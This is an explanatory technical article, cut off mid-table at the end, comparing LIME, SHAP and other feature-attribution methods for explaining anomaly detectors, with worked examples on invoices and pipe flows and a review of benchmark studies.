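# Comparing LIME, SHAP and other attribution methods for anomaly detectors when the right explanation is unknown

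## Anomaly detectors, feature attributions and three meanings of accuracy

An anomaly detector is a program that searches a dataset for records so different from the rest that a different process probably produced them, such as a thief's payment on a bank card or a reading from a failing pump. Most detectors are unsupervised, meaning they learn what normal records look like from data in which nobody has marked the anomalies. Each record consists of features, such as the fields of an invoice or the readings of every sensor in a plant at one moment. The detector turns these features into a single number, the anomaly score, and reports the record if the score passes a threshold its operators chose.

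An anomaly detector typically gives a score without a reason. LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods from general machine learning, can supply one by dividing the score among the features. It is hard to check whether they divide it correctly, because for most real anomalies nobody has recorded which features were at fault. Researchers have therefore planted their own anomalies, used labels from staged attacks and faults, or asked analysts to try out the explanations.

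### Three kinds of detector

An isolation forest consists of many random decision trees. To build each tree, the algorithm picks a feature at random, splits the records at a random value of that feature, and keeps splitting each part in the same way until every record is alone. A record close to many others takes many splits to separate, while a record far from the others takes few. The fewer splits a record needs on average across the trees, the higher its score. Scores approach 1 for likely anomalies and fall below 0.5 for normal records. *Anomaly detection using isolation* (Liu, 2017), a thesis by one of the method's inventors, bases the method on anomalies being few and different from other records.

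The local outlier factor compares the density of records around a given record with the density around its nearest neighbours. It divides the neighbours' average density by the record's own, so a value near 1 means that the record is about as crowded as its neighbours, and a much larger value means that it is more isolated. No fixed threshold works for every dataset, since 1.1 may mark an anomaly in one while 2 may be normal in another.

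An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a record into a shorter code and rebuilds the record from that code. After training on mostly normal data, it rebuilds normal records well and unusual ones badly. *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP* (Antwarg, Miller and colleagues, 2019) scores a record by its reconstruction error, the sum over all features of (*xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*)², where *xᵢ* is the true value of feature *i* and *x′ᵢ* the rebuilt one. In *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024) use closely related networks that predict the next reading of every sensor in an industrial control system from the preceding ones. The prediction error is the score, and they set the threshold so that only 0.05% of the errors on normal validation data exceed it.

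A reconstruction error is a sum over features, so each feature has a share of it. Raw-error ranking, the simplest explanation available, lists the features by that share. It can mislead because, as Takeishi and Kawahara (2020) point out in *On Anomaly Interpretation via Shapley Values*, a normal feature may show a large error when another feature that usually moves with it is abnormal. The local outlier factor does not come with such a breakdown. For the isolation forest, Diop (2026), in *Witnesses Explain Anomalies*, derived one from the depths at which the trees split on each feature, but it located planted anomalies no better than chance.

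No detector performs best on all data. Diop ran 17 of them on 47 datasets and found no statistically clear winner among the leaders. The measure was ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal record. The isolation forest averaged 0.76 and the local outlier factor 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing. Organisations therefore have reason to use different detectors for different problems. This is much of the appeal of post-hoc methods, which can explain a finished detector of any type without using its internals.

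### What an attribution adds to an alert

A feature attribution gives each feature's contribution to the anomaly score as a number. LIME and SHAP both obtain these numbers by altering the record and measuring how the detector's output changes.

Antwarg and colleagues illustrate the need for attributions with an invented prescription. A detector for drug abuse flags a large quantity of painkillers for a 30-year-old man with no other illnesses. Without an attribution, the expert has at best a list of which of the prescription's ten features have the largest errors. The attribution shows that the man's age, his clean medical history and a previous prescription five days earlier all led the autoencoder to predict a much smaller quantity, while a recent car accident raised the prediction. The expert can then check these details, and the accident may be an innocent reason for the large quantity.

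With thousands of features, an alert without an explanation can do more than waste an analyst's time. Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues (2015) note in *Sequential Feature Explanations for Anomaly Detection* that the analyst may dismiss a true anomaly because they never found the feature that reveals it. The system as a whole then misses the anomalies the detector fails to flag as well as those the analyst dismisses.

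SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (2026) gives a rough idea of the workload in security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organisation's networks. At 4,500 alerts a day and ten minutes each, the work takes 750 hours, or nearly 94 analysts on eight-hour shifts without a break. The ten minutes are an assumption, and the paper, which argues for more AI in such teams, was sponsored by the company TandemTrace. On those figures, an explanation that saved two minutes per alert would free 150 hours a day, if it pointed analysts in the right direction.

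### Faithful, correct, useful

An attribution can be accurate in three senses. It is faithful if it identifies what the detector relied on. It is correct if it identifies the features that caused the anomaly in the world. It is useful if it helps a person decide better or faster.

*A Survey on Explainable Anomaly Detection* (Li, Zhu and van Leeuwen, 2023) uses credit card fraud to show how these meanings of accuracy differ. The bank wants to find fraudulent payments, but its detector may only catch payments that are unusually large or come from a new place. The explanation method may then attribute an alert to the payment having been made at midnight. An explanation is faithful if it matches how the detector works and correct if it matches the actual fraud.

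An invented invoice makes the difference concrete. A clerk working late enters ten items at 50 euros each and types a total of 5,000 instead of 500. The firm's detector is an isolation forest. Totals at this firm range from 20 to 50,000, so 5,000 is nothing special, but hardly anyone enters invoices near midnight, and the hour alone is enough to isolate the record. Two methods explain the alert:

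| Feature | Value | Attribution A | Attribution B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 10 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Unit price | 50 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Total | 5,000 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Hour of entry | 23:40 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Days to pay | 30 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Attribution A is faithful, because changing the hour to 14:00 drops the score to normal, while changing the total to 500 barely moves it. But A is incorrect, because the total caused the harm, not the late hour. Attribution B is correct but unfaithful. An analyst who sees A may look up the overtime roster, find the clerk on it and close the alert, and the firm then overpays by 4,500 euros. Yet A is what the engineer who maintains the detector needs, since it shows that the detector reacts to overtime. B would prevent the overpayment, unless the accounting software already multiplies quantity by price, in which case B is correct but adds nothing.

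Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledged the same problem, that a faithful explanation will not help the analyst if the detector flagged a true anomaly for irrelevant reasons. They reasonably considered this beyond the control of the explanation method.

Diop measured correctness by shifting a few features of artificial records and computing the probability that an altered feature received a larger attribution than an untouched one. To measure faithfulness on 33 real datasets, Diop replaced the highest-ranked features with their median values and measured how fast the detector's score fell, then restored them and measured how fast it recovered. The resulting faithfulness measure is near 0 for random attributions and has a maximum of 1. ECOD, a detector that judges each feature by how extreme its value is, has a built-in explanation that scored 0.97 for correctness but only 0.29 for faithfulness.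 SHAP scored 0.89 and 0.52, and LIME 0.59 and 0.34.

The correctness test used artificial data and the faithfulness test used real data, so ECOD's drop may be due as much to the change of data as to the change of question. The methods also explained different detectors, since SHAP and LIME were applied to Diop's own detector, WAND, while ECOD's attributions explained ECOD's own scores. If a detector's score is spread evenly over many features, removing the top few barely changes it, so even an exact attribution gets a faithfulness result near zero.

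Measuring usefulness requires people. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, describes a scheme by Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim that sorts evaluations into those without people, those with lay people on simplified tasks, and those with experts on real tasks. Evaluations with experts remain rare, although they often matter most for a decision. Human annotations can't replace a faithfulness test, because the evidence a person marks in a text doesn't show what a model relied on.

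### Why ground truth is scarce

Ground truth here means an independent record of which features made a case anomalous. Researchers who study classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort records into known classes, lack an equivalent record too. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a benchmark for classifiers of tabular data, uses artificial tables on the premise that no true attribution exists for real ones. But a classifier's labels allow another test. The researcher plants a word in the training texts of one class, confirms that the trained model uses it, and then checks whether the attribution ranks it at the top. An unsupervised detector can't be tested this way because it has no classes to link the word to.

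Even labels for whole records are hard to get. *On Predictive Explanation of Data Anomalies* (2021) describes labelling in real applications as difficult or even impossible, and Fung and colleagues add that attacks on industrial plants are rare and that examples of them generalise poorly. A common workaround, which Siddiqui and colleagues used, is to take a classification dataset and treat one or more of its classes as anomalous. This labels each record but not its features.

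In *Detect, Explain, Interpret*, Stanzione, Barbe and colleagues (2026) compared nine existing benchmarks for anomalies in time series and found that none labelled individual sensors or metrics. However, SWaT and WADI, the recordings from two water systems in Singapore that Fung and colleagues used, do name the sensors and actuators (such as valves and pumps) that operators manipulated. Stanzione and colleagues then built SHAD, a benchmark of 215 recordings of a storage system with 171 metrics each, in which engineers deliberately cut off disks, blocked servers' network traffic and killed processes. All three datasets have feature labels because somebody caused the anomalies and knew what they had touched.

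For anomalies that were not created artificially, researchers need a substitute for the correct explanation. Takeishi and Kawahara compared all the normal test records with all the anomalous ones, found the feature that differed most between the two groups, and checked whether the attributions for individual records ranked it first. But that feature describes the anomalous group as a whole, and an individual patient in their thyroid data may be unusual for some other reason.

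Several answers may be valid even when the whole record is known. The invented invoice would make equal sense if the total were changed to 500, the quantity to 100, or the unit price to 500. The five fields aren't enough to tell which of the three the clerk got wrong.

### Scoring an explanation against ground truth

Suppose experimenters alter two features of a normal invoice, the total and the days to pay. An attribution method ranks the five features in this order: total, hour, days to pay, quantity, unit price.

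Precision is the share of the reported features that belong to the ground truth, and recall is the share of the ground truth that is reported. If the explanation lists only its top two features, total and hour, it includes one of the two altered features, so precision and recall are both 1/2. Listing the top three raises precision to 2/3 and recall to 1. Listing all five keeps recall at 1 but lowers precision to 2/5, so a method scored on recall alone can do well by listing many features.

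The other two measures suit experiments in which each alert has one altered feature. Suppose there are three such invoices, and the altered feature ranks first in one, second in another and fourth in the last. Top-*k* accuracy is the share of alerts in which the altered feature is among the *k* highest-ranked features. Here top-1 accuracy is 1/3 and top-3 accuracy is 2/3. Mean reciprocal rank divides 1 by the altered feature's rank in each alert and averages the results, which here gives (1 + 1/2 + 1/4) / 3, or about 0.58.

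Mean reciprocal rank and top-k accuracy both depend heavily on the number of features. A random ordering of five features has an expected mean reciprocal rank of 0.46 and a top-3 accuracy of 60%, so the results for the three invoices are barely better than chance. With 100 features, a random ordering would have a mean reciprocal rank of about 0.05, and 0.58 would be a strong result. Top-1 accuracy is also limited when one anomaly has several altered features, because only one feature can rank first. Fung and colleagues score each manipulated sensor separately, so an attack on two sensors at once can count as at most one top-1 success.

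### Altered features or involved features

All of these measures need a list of right answers, which researchers draw up in two ways. One way is to treat the features that somebody altered as the ground truth. Takeishi and Kawahara shifted one or three features of a normal record by one to two standard deviations and counted those features as the truth. Fung and colleagues count the manipulated sensor or actuator, although other parts of the plant also become unusual in response.

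The other convention counts every feature in the broken relationship as part of the correct explanation. Antwarg and colleagues generated records in which *X₅* = *X₁* + *X₂*, then overwrote *X₅* with a random number. Because the rule can also be written as *X₁* = *X₅* − *X₂* or *X₂* = *X₅* − *X₁*, they expected a good explanation to name all three features.

The choice can turn a perfect mark into a poor one. For the invoice with the mistyped total, two explanations fare as follows:

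| Features reported | Truth is the total (altered) | Truth is quantity, unit price and total (involved) |
|---|---|---|
| Total | precision 1, recall 1 | precision 1, recall 1/3 |
| Quantity, unit price, total | precision 1/3, recall 1 | precision 1, recall 1 |

Operators who must send someone to inspect a sensor have good reason to prefer the first convention. However, it may require an answer that the data do not contain, as with the three possible repairs of the invoice. A method that blamed all three fields equally would match the evidence but score worse for it. Requiring a single answer is reasonable when the alteration pushes a value outside its own usual range, or when a recording shows which sensor moved first.

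The second convention avoids that unfairness but makes it hard to decide which readings to leave out. In a connected plant, a fault can disturb dozens of readings downstream, and an explanation that listed them all would give the operator little idea of where to start. In SHAD, the labels mark only the metrics of the component that the engineers disabled, and a separate annotation lists the other metrics involved in the same failure, so researchers can score one explanation under both conventions.

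## One altered record explained by LIME and by SHAP

Suppose two pipes feed a third, and a sensor on each measures the flow. In every normal record, *x₃* = *x₁* + *x₂*. A detector that has learned this rule scores a record by (*x₃* − *x₁* − *x₂*)², so normal records score 0. The record (0.5, 0.5, 2) scores (2 − 0.5 − 0.5)² = 1, and the detector flags it as an anomaly.

Several normal records could have turned into this one. It may have been (0.5, 0.5, 1) before a fault doubled the third reading, (1, 1, 2) before a fault halved the first two, or (1.5, 0.5, 2) before a fault changed only *x₁*.

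### LIME: a linear model around the record

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME for classifiers, but it works for any model that outputs a number. Near one record, it replaces the model with a linear one that a person can read:

1. Create many altered copies of the record. For a text, this means deleting random words.
2. Run the original model on every copy. For a detector, the output *f* is the anomaly score.
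3. Weight each copy by its closeness to the record, π = exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is the distance between the two and σ, the kernel width, sets how quickly the weight falls.
4. Fit the linear model *g* that minimises the sum of π · (*f* − *g*)² over all copies.
5. Report the coefficients of *g* as the attributions.

Ribeiro and colleagues keep explanations short by first selecting a fixed number of features with lasso, a regression that sets many coefficients to zero. They then fit the linear model to only those features.

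At the record (0.5, 0.5, 2), raising *x₃* by 0.1 gives a score of 1.21 and lowering it by 0.1 gives 0.81, a slope of 0.4/0.2 = 2. The same changes to *x₁* or *x₂* give a slope of −2. LIME's weights are therefore about (−2, −2, 2), all equal in size.

The signs of the tied weights don't show which sensor is faulty. A positive weight on *x₃* only means that raising *x₃* further would raise the score. If the fault had lowered *x₃* to 0 instead of raising it to 2, the weights would be (2, 2, −2). An analyst who took positive weights to indicate the faulty sensors would then suspect *x₁* and *x₂*, although the fault was still in *x₃*.

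The LIME library works differently by default. According to its documentation, it creates 5,000 copies, centres them on the mean of the training data instead of the record, and divides each numerical feature into quartiles. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) explain in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* that, for each feature of each copy, the library picks a quartile at random and draws a value from within it. The linear model then receives only a yes or no for each feature, indicating whether the copy's value falls in the same quartile as the record's.

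Every record in the same quartiles therefore gets the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. LIME cannot distinguish a reading just inside the top quartile from the highest reading in the training data. This is a problem for anomaly detection, where how extreme a value is often matters most. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) notes that the quartiles also remove the obvious link between LIME's weights and the slope of the model, which is why the default settings do not produce (−2, −2, 2).

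LIME's default neighbourhood is also not very local. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) describes the sampled copies as closer to a global neighbourhood than a local one, with the distance weights as a counterbalance. That counterbalance is weak at the default kernel width, which is 0.75 times the square root of the number of features. A copy that shares no quartile with the record still has 41% of the weight of one that shares them all, however many features there are.

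Suppose that in normal data for the pipes, *x₁* and *x₂* vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. LIME's default settings then give weights of roughly (−0.1, −0.1, 0.2). These weights rank *x₃* first, but the fitted linear model predicts less than half of the record's true score of 1, so it explains the score poorly.

Garreau and von Luxburg found that when the original model is linear, LIME's weights are proportional to the model's coefficients, and features the model ignores get a weight of zero up to sampling noise. But they found misleading artefacts for models that cut the data into boxes, such as decision trees, and the same probably applies to isolation forests. They also showed that a weight can drop to zero at certain kernel widths.

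### SHAP: dividing the score among the features

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. Here the players are the features and the gain is the anomaly score. Let *v*(*S*) be the score when only the features in the set *S*, called a coalition, keep their values from the record and the rest are absent. With *M* features, the attribution to feature *i* is

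φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*! ] · [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ],

where the sum runs over every coalition *S* without *i*. The second bracket is the change in the score when feature *i* joins the coalition. The first is the share of all possible orders of adding the features in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*. The result is the feature's average effect over all orders.

Lundberg and Lee proved that SHAP values are the only explanations that add up one number per feature and have these three properties. The attributions sum to the model's output minus a base value, and absent features get zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every coalition, its attribution does not fall.

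A detector cannot usually score a record with a missing value, so SHAP fills the gaps from reference data. If *x₂* and *x₃* are absent and the reference is (1, 1, 2), the detector scores (0.5, 1, 2), which gives 0.25. The full set of coalition values is:

| Features kept from the record | Reference (0.5, 0.5, 1) | Reference (1, 1, 2) | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *x₁* | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
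| *x₂* | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| *x₃* | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| *x₁*, *x₂* | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| *x₁*, *x₃* | 1 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| *x₂*, *x₃* | 1 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the reference (1, 1, 2), the attribution to *x₁* is 1/3 · (0.25 − 0) + 1/6 · (1 − 0.25) + 1/6 · (0.25 − 0) + 1/3 · (1 − 0.25) = 0.5. By symmetry *x₂* also gets 0.5, which leaves 0 for *x₃*. With the reference (0.5, 0.5, 1), the attributions are (0, 0, 1). With both records as reference data, the attributions are (0.25, 0.25, 0.5).

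Both references are normal, yet the attribution to *x₃* ranges from none of the score to all of it. For this score, any normal reference (*r₁*, *r₂*, *r₃*) gives the attributions (*r₁* − 0.5, *r₂* − 0.5, 2 − *r₃*), so each feature's attribution is the difference between its value and the reference value. The reference (1.5, 0.5, 2), for example, gives (1, 0, 0) and puts the whole score on *x₁*. With many reference records, their averages replace *r₁*, *r₂* and *r₃*.

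Three features have eight coalitions, but 30 have more than a billion, so Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP evaluates only a sample of them. Like LIME, it then fits a weighted linear model to the results. It gives each coalition *S* the weight (*M* − 1) / [C(*M*, |*S*|) · |*S*| · (*M* − |*S*|)], where C(*M*, |*S*|) is the number of coalitions of size |*S*|. Lundberg and Lee proved that this weighting yields the Shapley values, whereas LIME's weights do not.

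According to the SHAP library's documentation, the default is 2*M* + 2,048 evaluations, or 2,108 for 30 features. Since version 0.47.0, the library has also kept only ten features in each explanation by default. If an experimenter alters 15 features, an explanation with this setting can include at most ten of them.

### One record, several causes

Suppose an explanation reports every feature whose attribution is not zero. Each cell below gives precision and then recall, for two possible histories of the record and for the convention that counts every feature in the broken rule:

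| Explanation | *x₃* was altered | *x₁* and *x₂* were altered | All three are involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, reference (0.5, 0.5, 1) | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1/3 |
| SHAP, reference (1, 1, 2) | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 2/3 |
| SHAP, both references | 1/3, 1 | 2/3, 1 | 1, 1 |
| LIME, small changes | 1/3, 1 | 2/3, 1 | 1, 1 |

With either single reference, SHAP gets a perfect score or zero depending on the record's history, which can't be determined from the record. The record and the detector are identical in both histories, so any method that uses only these must give the same answer for both, and that answer must be wrong or incomplete for at least one.

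SHAP with both references and LIME score the same here, but they differ on a test that checks only the top-ranked feature. SHAP ranks *x₃* first, which is right if *x₃* was altered and wrong if the other two features were. LIME ties all three features, so picking one at random is right with probability 1/3 in the first case and 2/3 in the second.

Takeishi and Kawahara point out that rigorously finding anomalous features requires a physical or causal model of the system. Without one, the usual range of each flow or a log of which reading changed first is sometimes enough to identify them.

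### Choosing the reference data

The SHAP documentation suggests using the whole training set as reference data for small problems. For larger ones, it suggests either a single reference record or a summary made by *k*-means, which groups similar records and represents each group by its centre. In industrial monitoring, *ShaTS* (2025) averages the model's output over a representative sample of the training data.

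*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) points out that tabular data rarely have a natural neutral record, and that choosing between zeros, means and medians as the reference can fundamentally change the explanation. For the pipes, (0, 0, 0) obeys the rule, but using it as the reference produces attributions of (−0.5, −0.5, 2), so *x₃* receives twice the total score. If the reference data are a random sample, another draw may also change the explanation. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) lists this among the reasons why SHAP can explain the same record and model differently on different runs.

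Lundberg and Lee originally defined *v*(*S*) as the model's expected output given the known features, which requires no replacement values of this kind. If *x₁* and *x₂* are both 0.5, a normal *x₃* must be 1 and the expected score is 0. If *x₁* is 0.5 and *x₃* is 2, a normal *x₂* must be 1.5, and the expected score is again 0. As long as such normal records exist, every coalition missing at least one feature has the value 0. The attributions are therefore (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which matches the evidence in the record.

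To make the calculation practical, Lundberg and Lee then assume that the features are independent, which justifies filling the gaps with values from unrelated records. The rule *x₃* = *x₁* + *x₂* violates that assumption, as would most rules worth training a detector on. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that the two versions agree only if the features are independent. Estimating the conditional version is especially hard for anomalies because the training data contain few or no records like them.

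A compromise is to pick different reference data for each anomaly. Noorchenarboo and Grolinger (2025), in *Explaining deep learning-based anomaly detection in energy consumption data*, did this for electricity use in a home, a factory, a clinic, a shop and an office building. Their networks forecast the next hour from ten features over the previous 48 hours, and the detector flags readings far from the forecast. For each anomaly, they used the 100 most similar 48-hour windows in the training data as reference data, giving extra weight to the features that mattered most overall when measuring similarity.

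In one example from the home, the network predicted a consumption of 1.60 and the meter read 4.75. Month was the most important feature when the reference data were chosen at random, but past consumption and weather were the most important when the reference data were windows similar to the one being explained. The second explanation sounds more sensible, but it couldn't be checked because nobody knew why consumption had jumped.

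Noorchenarboo and Grolinger tested the idea with five explanation methods, including LIME and several versions of SHAP. Attribution variability fell in all 25 combinations of building and method, by about 38% on average, and 15 of the reductions were statistically significant. But they measured variability as the spread of a feature's attributions across different anomalies, so a method that gave every anomaly the same explanation would score best, even though anomalies with different causes should have different explanations.

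Some of the reduction is also automatic, because SHAP's attributions sum to the forecast minus the average forecast on the reference data. Similar windows tend to have similar forecasts, so tailoring the reference data usually makes this difference smaller. The study shows that tailored reference data give steadier explanations, but leaves open whether they are more correct.

Similarity would not settle the pipe example either. Noorchenarboo and Grolinger measure it by the angle between records, ignoring their length. Since (1, 1, 2) is twice (0.5, 0.5, 1), both are equally similar to the anomaly. By ordinary distance, the nearest normal record is (0.83, 0.83, 1.67), which again gives equal thirds.

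### A Shapley method designed for anomaly scores

Takeishi and Kawahara argue that the reference values should depend on the coalition as well as on the record. They define *v*(*S*) as the lowest anomaly score obtainable near the record by changing only the features outside *S*. If changing those features can bring the score down to normal, the features in *S* are not anomalous by themselves. In the pipe example, changing any one reading is enough to restore the rule, so every coalition of fewer than three readings has the value 0 and the attributions are again (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

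Finding the lowest score for every coalition takes too long, so the method uses two shortcuts. It replaces the search region with a penalty on large changes, measured relative to the size of each value. It also runs the search only for the empty coalition and for each feature alone, then averages those solutions to fill in the features missing from larger coalitions. In the pipe example, the shortcuts change the attributions from equal thirds to about (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). A given change incurs the smallest penalty when made to the largest reading, *x₃*, so *x₃* gets the largest share for a reason unrelated to the fault.

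In their main experiment, Takeishi and Kawahara altered one feature in each of 100 normal records, for every combination of six datasets and four detectors. Kernel SHAP with eight *k*-means centres as reference data had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.39, averaged over the 24 combinations. Changing only the reference data, to the record's eight nearest neighbours in the training data, raised this to 0.60. Their own method scored 0.66 and beat the *k*-means version in 22 of the 24 combinations.

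Raw-error ranking did surprisingly well in the same results. It averaged 0.72, the same as Takeishi and Kawahara's method, over the six combinations in which the score was an autoencoder's reconstruction error. Their method's advantage came from other detectors. For Gaussian mixture models, which score a record by how improbable it is, their method averaged almost 0.8, compared with about 0.5 for ranking the features by their individual improbability. Takeishi and Kawahara suspect that their way of altering features, which ignored the rest of the record, favored the simple rankings.

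The results on real anomalies were much less clear. In the breast cancer data, the answers could only be compared with the feature that best separated the two groups, and the proposed method scored between 0.28 and 0.55 depending on the detector. A random ordering of the nine features would score 0.31.

Dividing an anomaly score among related features can mislead when only one of them is at fault. Blum, Fang and Freytag (2025), in *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization*, studied two correlated sensors, with a score based on how improbable their readings are under normal conditions. Suppose the readings normally have a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. If a fault drives one sensor to 10 while the healthy one reads 0, the Shapley values, leaving out constants, are about 157 for the faulty sensor and 107 for the healthy one.

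The healthy sensor's share grows with the square of the fault, so a large enough fault pushes it past any fixed threshold. In some of their simulations, the probability of falsely flagging the healthy sensor approached one. Scoring each sensor by its own reading alone avoided this. They also proved that when the sensors are independent, this test flags exactly the same sensors as the Shapley value, with much less computation. But it works because the fault pushes one reading far outside its usual range. If 0.5 and 2 are both ordinary flows for the pipes, scoring each reading alone would not reveal the anomaly.

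### Explaining the total score or one feature's error

An autoencoder's score is a sum of per-feature errors, so a user can explain either the total or one feature's error. Suppose a network predicts each of three flows from the other two. For the record (0.5, 0.5, 2) it predicts 1.5, 1.5 and 1. Each prediction is off by 1, so ranking the features by raw error gives a tie.

To learn more about *x₃*, a user might ask SHAP to explain the predicted value of 1, much as Antwarg and colleagues explained the predicted quantity of painkillers. With the reference (1, 1, 2), the prediction falls from 2 to 1, and *x₁* and *x₂* account for −0.5 each. With the reference (0.5, 0.5, 1), the prediction stays at 1 and every attribution is zero, even though the reading is twice the predicted value. This happens because the network does not use the reading of *x₃* to predict *x₃*. Noorchenarboo and Grolinger's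 explanations have the same limitation, since they explain a forecast that does not take the surprising meter reading as an input.

Explaining the error itself, (*x₃* − *x₁* − *x₂*)², includes the reading again and gives attributions of (0, 0, 1) for that reference. With the same reference data, the Shapley values for the total score equal the sum of those for each feature's error. An analyst can therefore start with the total and then break it down by feature without the two explanations contradicting each other.

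## Data built from known rules: hand-made autoencoders and digital circuits

Experimenters who write the rule for normal records know which features belong together, and if they also break the rule, they know where it was broken. Antwarg and colleagues (2019) used sums of random numbers for this. *Evaluating Anomaly Explanations Using Ground Truth* (Antwarg Friedman, Galed and colleagues, 2024) used faulty digital circuits. The studies share a first author, Liat Antwarg, and two co-authors. SHAP beat LIME in both, but part of its lead comes from how the tests work, and in some tests random guesses did at least as well as LIME.

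### Explaining one badly rebuilt feature at a time

Antwarg and colleagues explain an autoencoder's alert in three steps:

1. Compute the reconstruction error of each feature and pick the features with the largest errors.
2. For each of these, run Kernel SHAP with the rebuilt value of that feature as the output to explain. Every input feature gets an attribution for that one rebuilt value.
3. Sort the attributions by sign. If the actual value is higher than the rebuilt one, the inputs that pushed the rebuilt value down contributed to the anomaly, and those that pushed it up offset it. If the actual value is lower, the signs swap roles.

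Raw-error ranking ends with the first step. The other two steps add the reasons why the autoencoder expected a different value.

Suppose *X₁* and *X₂* each average 0.5 in normal data and the network rebuilds *X₅* as *X₁* + *X₂*. In one record *X₁* is 0.2 and *X₂* is 0.3, but a fault has changed *X₅* from 0.5 to 1.6. Its error, (1.6 − 0.5)² = 1.21, is the largest, so the method uses SHAP to explain why the network rebuilt *X₅* as 0.5 when the average is 1.0. SHAP attributes −0.3 to *X₁* and −0.2 to *X₂*. Both moved the rebuilt value further from 1.6, so both contributed to the error. The explanation therefore covers all three features in the broken rule, with *X₅* as the badly rebuilt one and *X₁* and *X₂* as the reasons.

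### Two sums and 5,000 broken records

Antwarg and colleagues tested the method on a million artificial records with six features, where *X₅* = *X₁* + *X₂* and *X₆* = *X₃* + *X₄*. They set the autoencoder's weights by hand instead of training it, so they knew which inputs it used for which outputs. They then altered 5,000 records and compared the explanations with the ground truth, all the features in the broken sum. Seven explanations did not match, but all seven did when SHAP had a larger reference set.

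Luck cannot explain that result, because random guessing would have matched about 250 of the 5,000 records. There are 20 ways to choose three features out of six. But the task suits the method very well. When a function is linear, the Shapley value of an input is its coefficient times its distance from the reference average. *X₃* and *X₄* have no influence on the rebuilt *X₅*, so they get zero, while *X₁* gets zero only if it equals its reference average. A few such coincidences may have caused the seven mismatches, since changing the reference set moves the average.

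Garreau and von Luxburg showed that LIME's weights are proportional to the coefficients when the model is linear, so LIME should pass this test too. The test is a good check that a method does what its inventors intended, but it is little help in choosing between methods.

Setting the weights by hand to follow the rule removes one source of doubt, because a faithful explanation is then also a correct one. A trained network might instead rebuild *X₅* largely by copying it. An explanation that left out *X₁* and *X₂* would then be faithful to the network, but the experimenters would count it as wrong.

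Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built the *XAI-Units* benchmark by pairing artificial datasets with neural networks whose logic they designed themselves. They argue that ground truth from artificial data is trustworthy only when the experimenters also make the model by hand, because several models can fit the same data equally well while relying on different features. Such a test does not show whether a detector trained on real data would have learned the designed rule.

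### Irrelevant features in real data

The right explanation is unknown for most real anomalies, but an experimenter can know that some features are wrong answers. Antwarg and colleagues checked where SHAP and LIME ranked noise features that were irrelevant to the output. They used two public datasets, one of credit card payments and one of network connections from the KDD Cup 1999 data-mining contest. SHAP ranked the noise features lower than LIME did (p < 0.001).

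Sampling noise in LIME's weights is a likely reason for the difference, because it can push an ignored feature above a real one with a small weight. In the journal version, *Explaining anomalies detected by autoencoders using Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021), Antwarg and colleagues call SHAP more robust than LIME. A low p-value is evidence of a difference but doesn't measure its size. A method could also rank every noise feature last and still put the remaining features in the wrong order.

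### Replacing the blamed features

In their last computational test, Antwarg and colleagues replaced the features that an explanation blamed with ordinary values and ran the autoencoder again. If the explanation was right, the error should fall. They also replaced randomly chosen features as a control. The mean reconstruction errors were:

| Features replaced | Credit card data | KDD Cup 1999 data |
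|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0252 | 0.0005 |
| Those SHAP blamed | 0.0173 | 0.0006 |
| Those LIME blamed | 0.0189 | 0.0023 |
| Random | 0.0181 | 0.0017 |

On the credit card data, replacing the features SHAP picked with ordinary values cut the autoencoder's error by 31%, compared with 28% for random features and 25% for LIME's. Random replacement achieved nine tenths of SHAP's reduction, so most of the drop had little to do with choosing the right features. Autoencoders rebuild ordinary values easily, so inserting them almost anywhere removes some error. SHAP reduced the error by 0.0008 more than random choice did, and LIME by 0.0008 less.

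On the KDD data, replacing features with their mean values raised the error by a fifth for SHAP's features, more than tripled it for random ones and more than quadrupled it for LIME's. The starting error was only a fiftieth of that on the credit card data, so there was little error to remove. The safest way to do well in such a test is to choose features that are already at their mean, which would be worthless as an explanation but would score better than SHAP here because replacing those features changes nothing.

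In the three-pipe example, where *x₃* = *x₁* + *x₂*, replacing a value with its average can create an anomaly. As before, *x₁* and *x₂* vary between 0 and 1, and the three flows average 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The record (0.9, 0.9, 1.8) is normal and scores 0. Replacing *x₁* with its average gives (0.5, 0.9, 1.8), which breaks the rule and scores 0.16, even though 0.5 is an ordinary flow for that pipe.

Now suppose a fault changes *x₃* in the same record from 1.8 to 1.0:

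| Features set to their average | Record | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0.9, 0.9, 1.0) | 0.64 |
| *x₃*, the faulty one | (0.9, 0.9, 1.0) | 0.64 |
| *x₁* | (0.5, 0.9, 1.0) | 0.16 |
| *x₁* and *x₂* | (0.5, 0.5, 1.0) | 0 |

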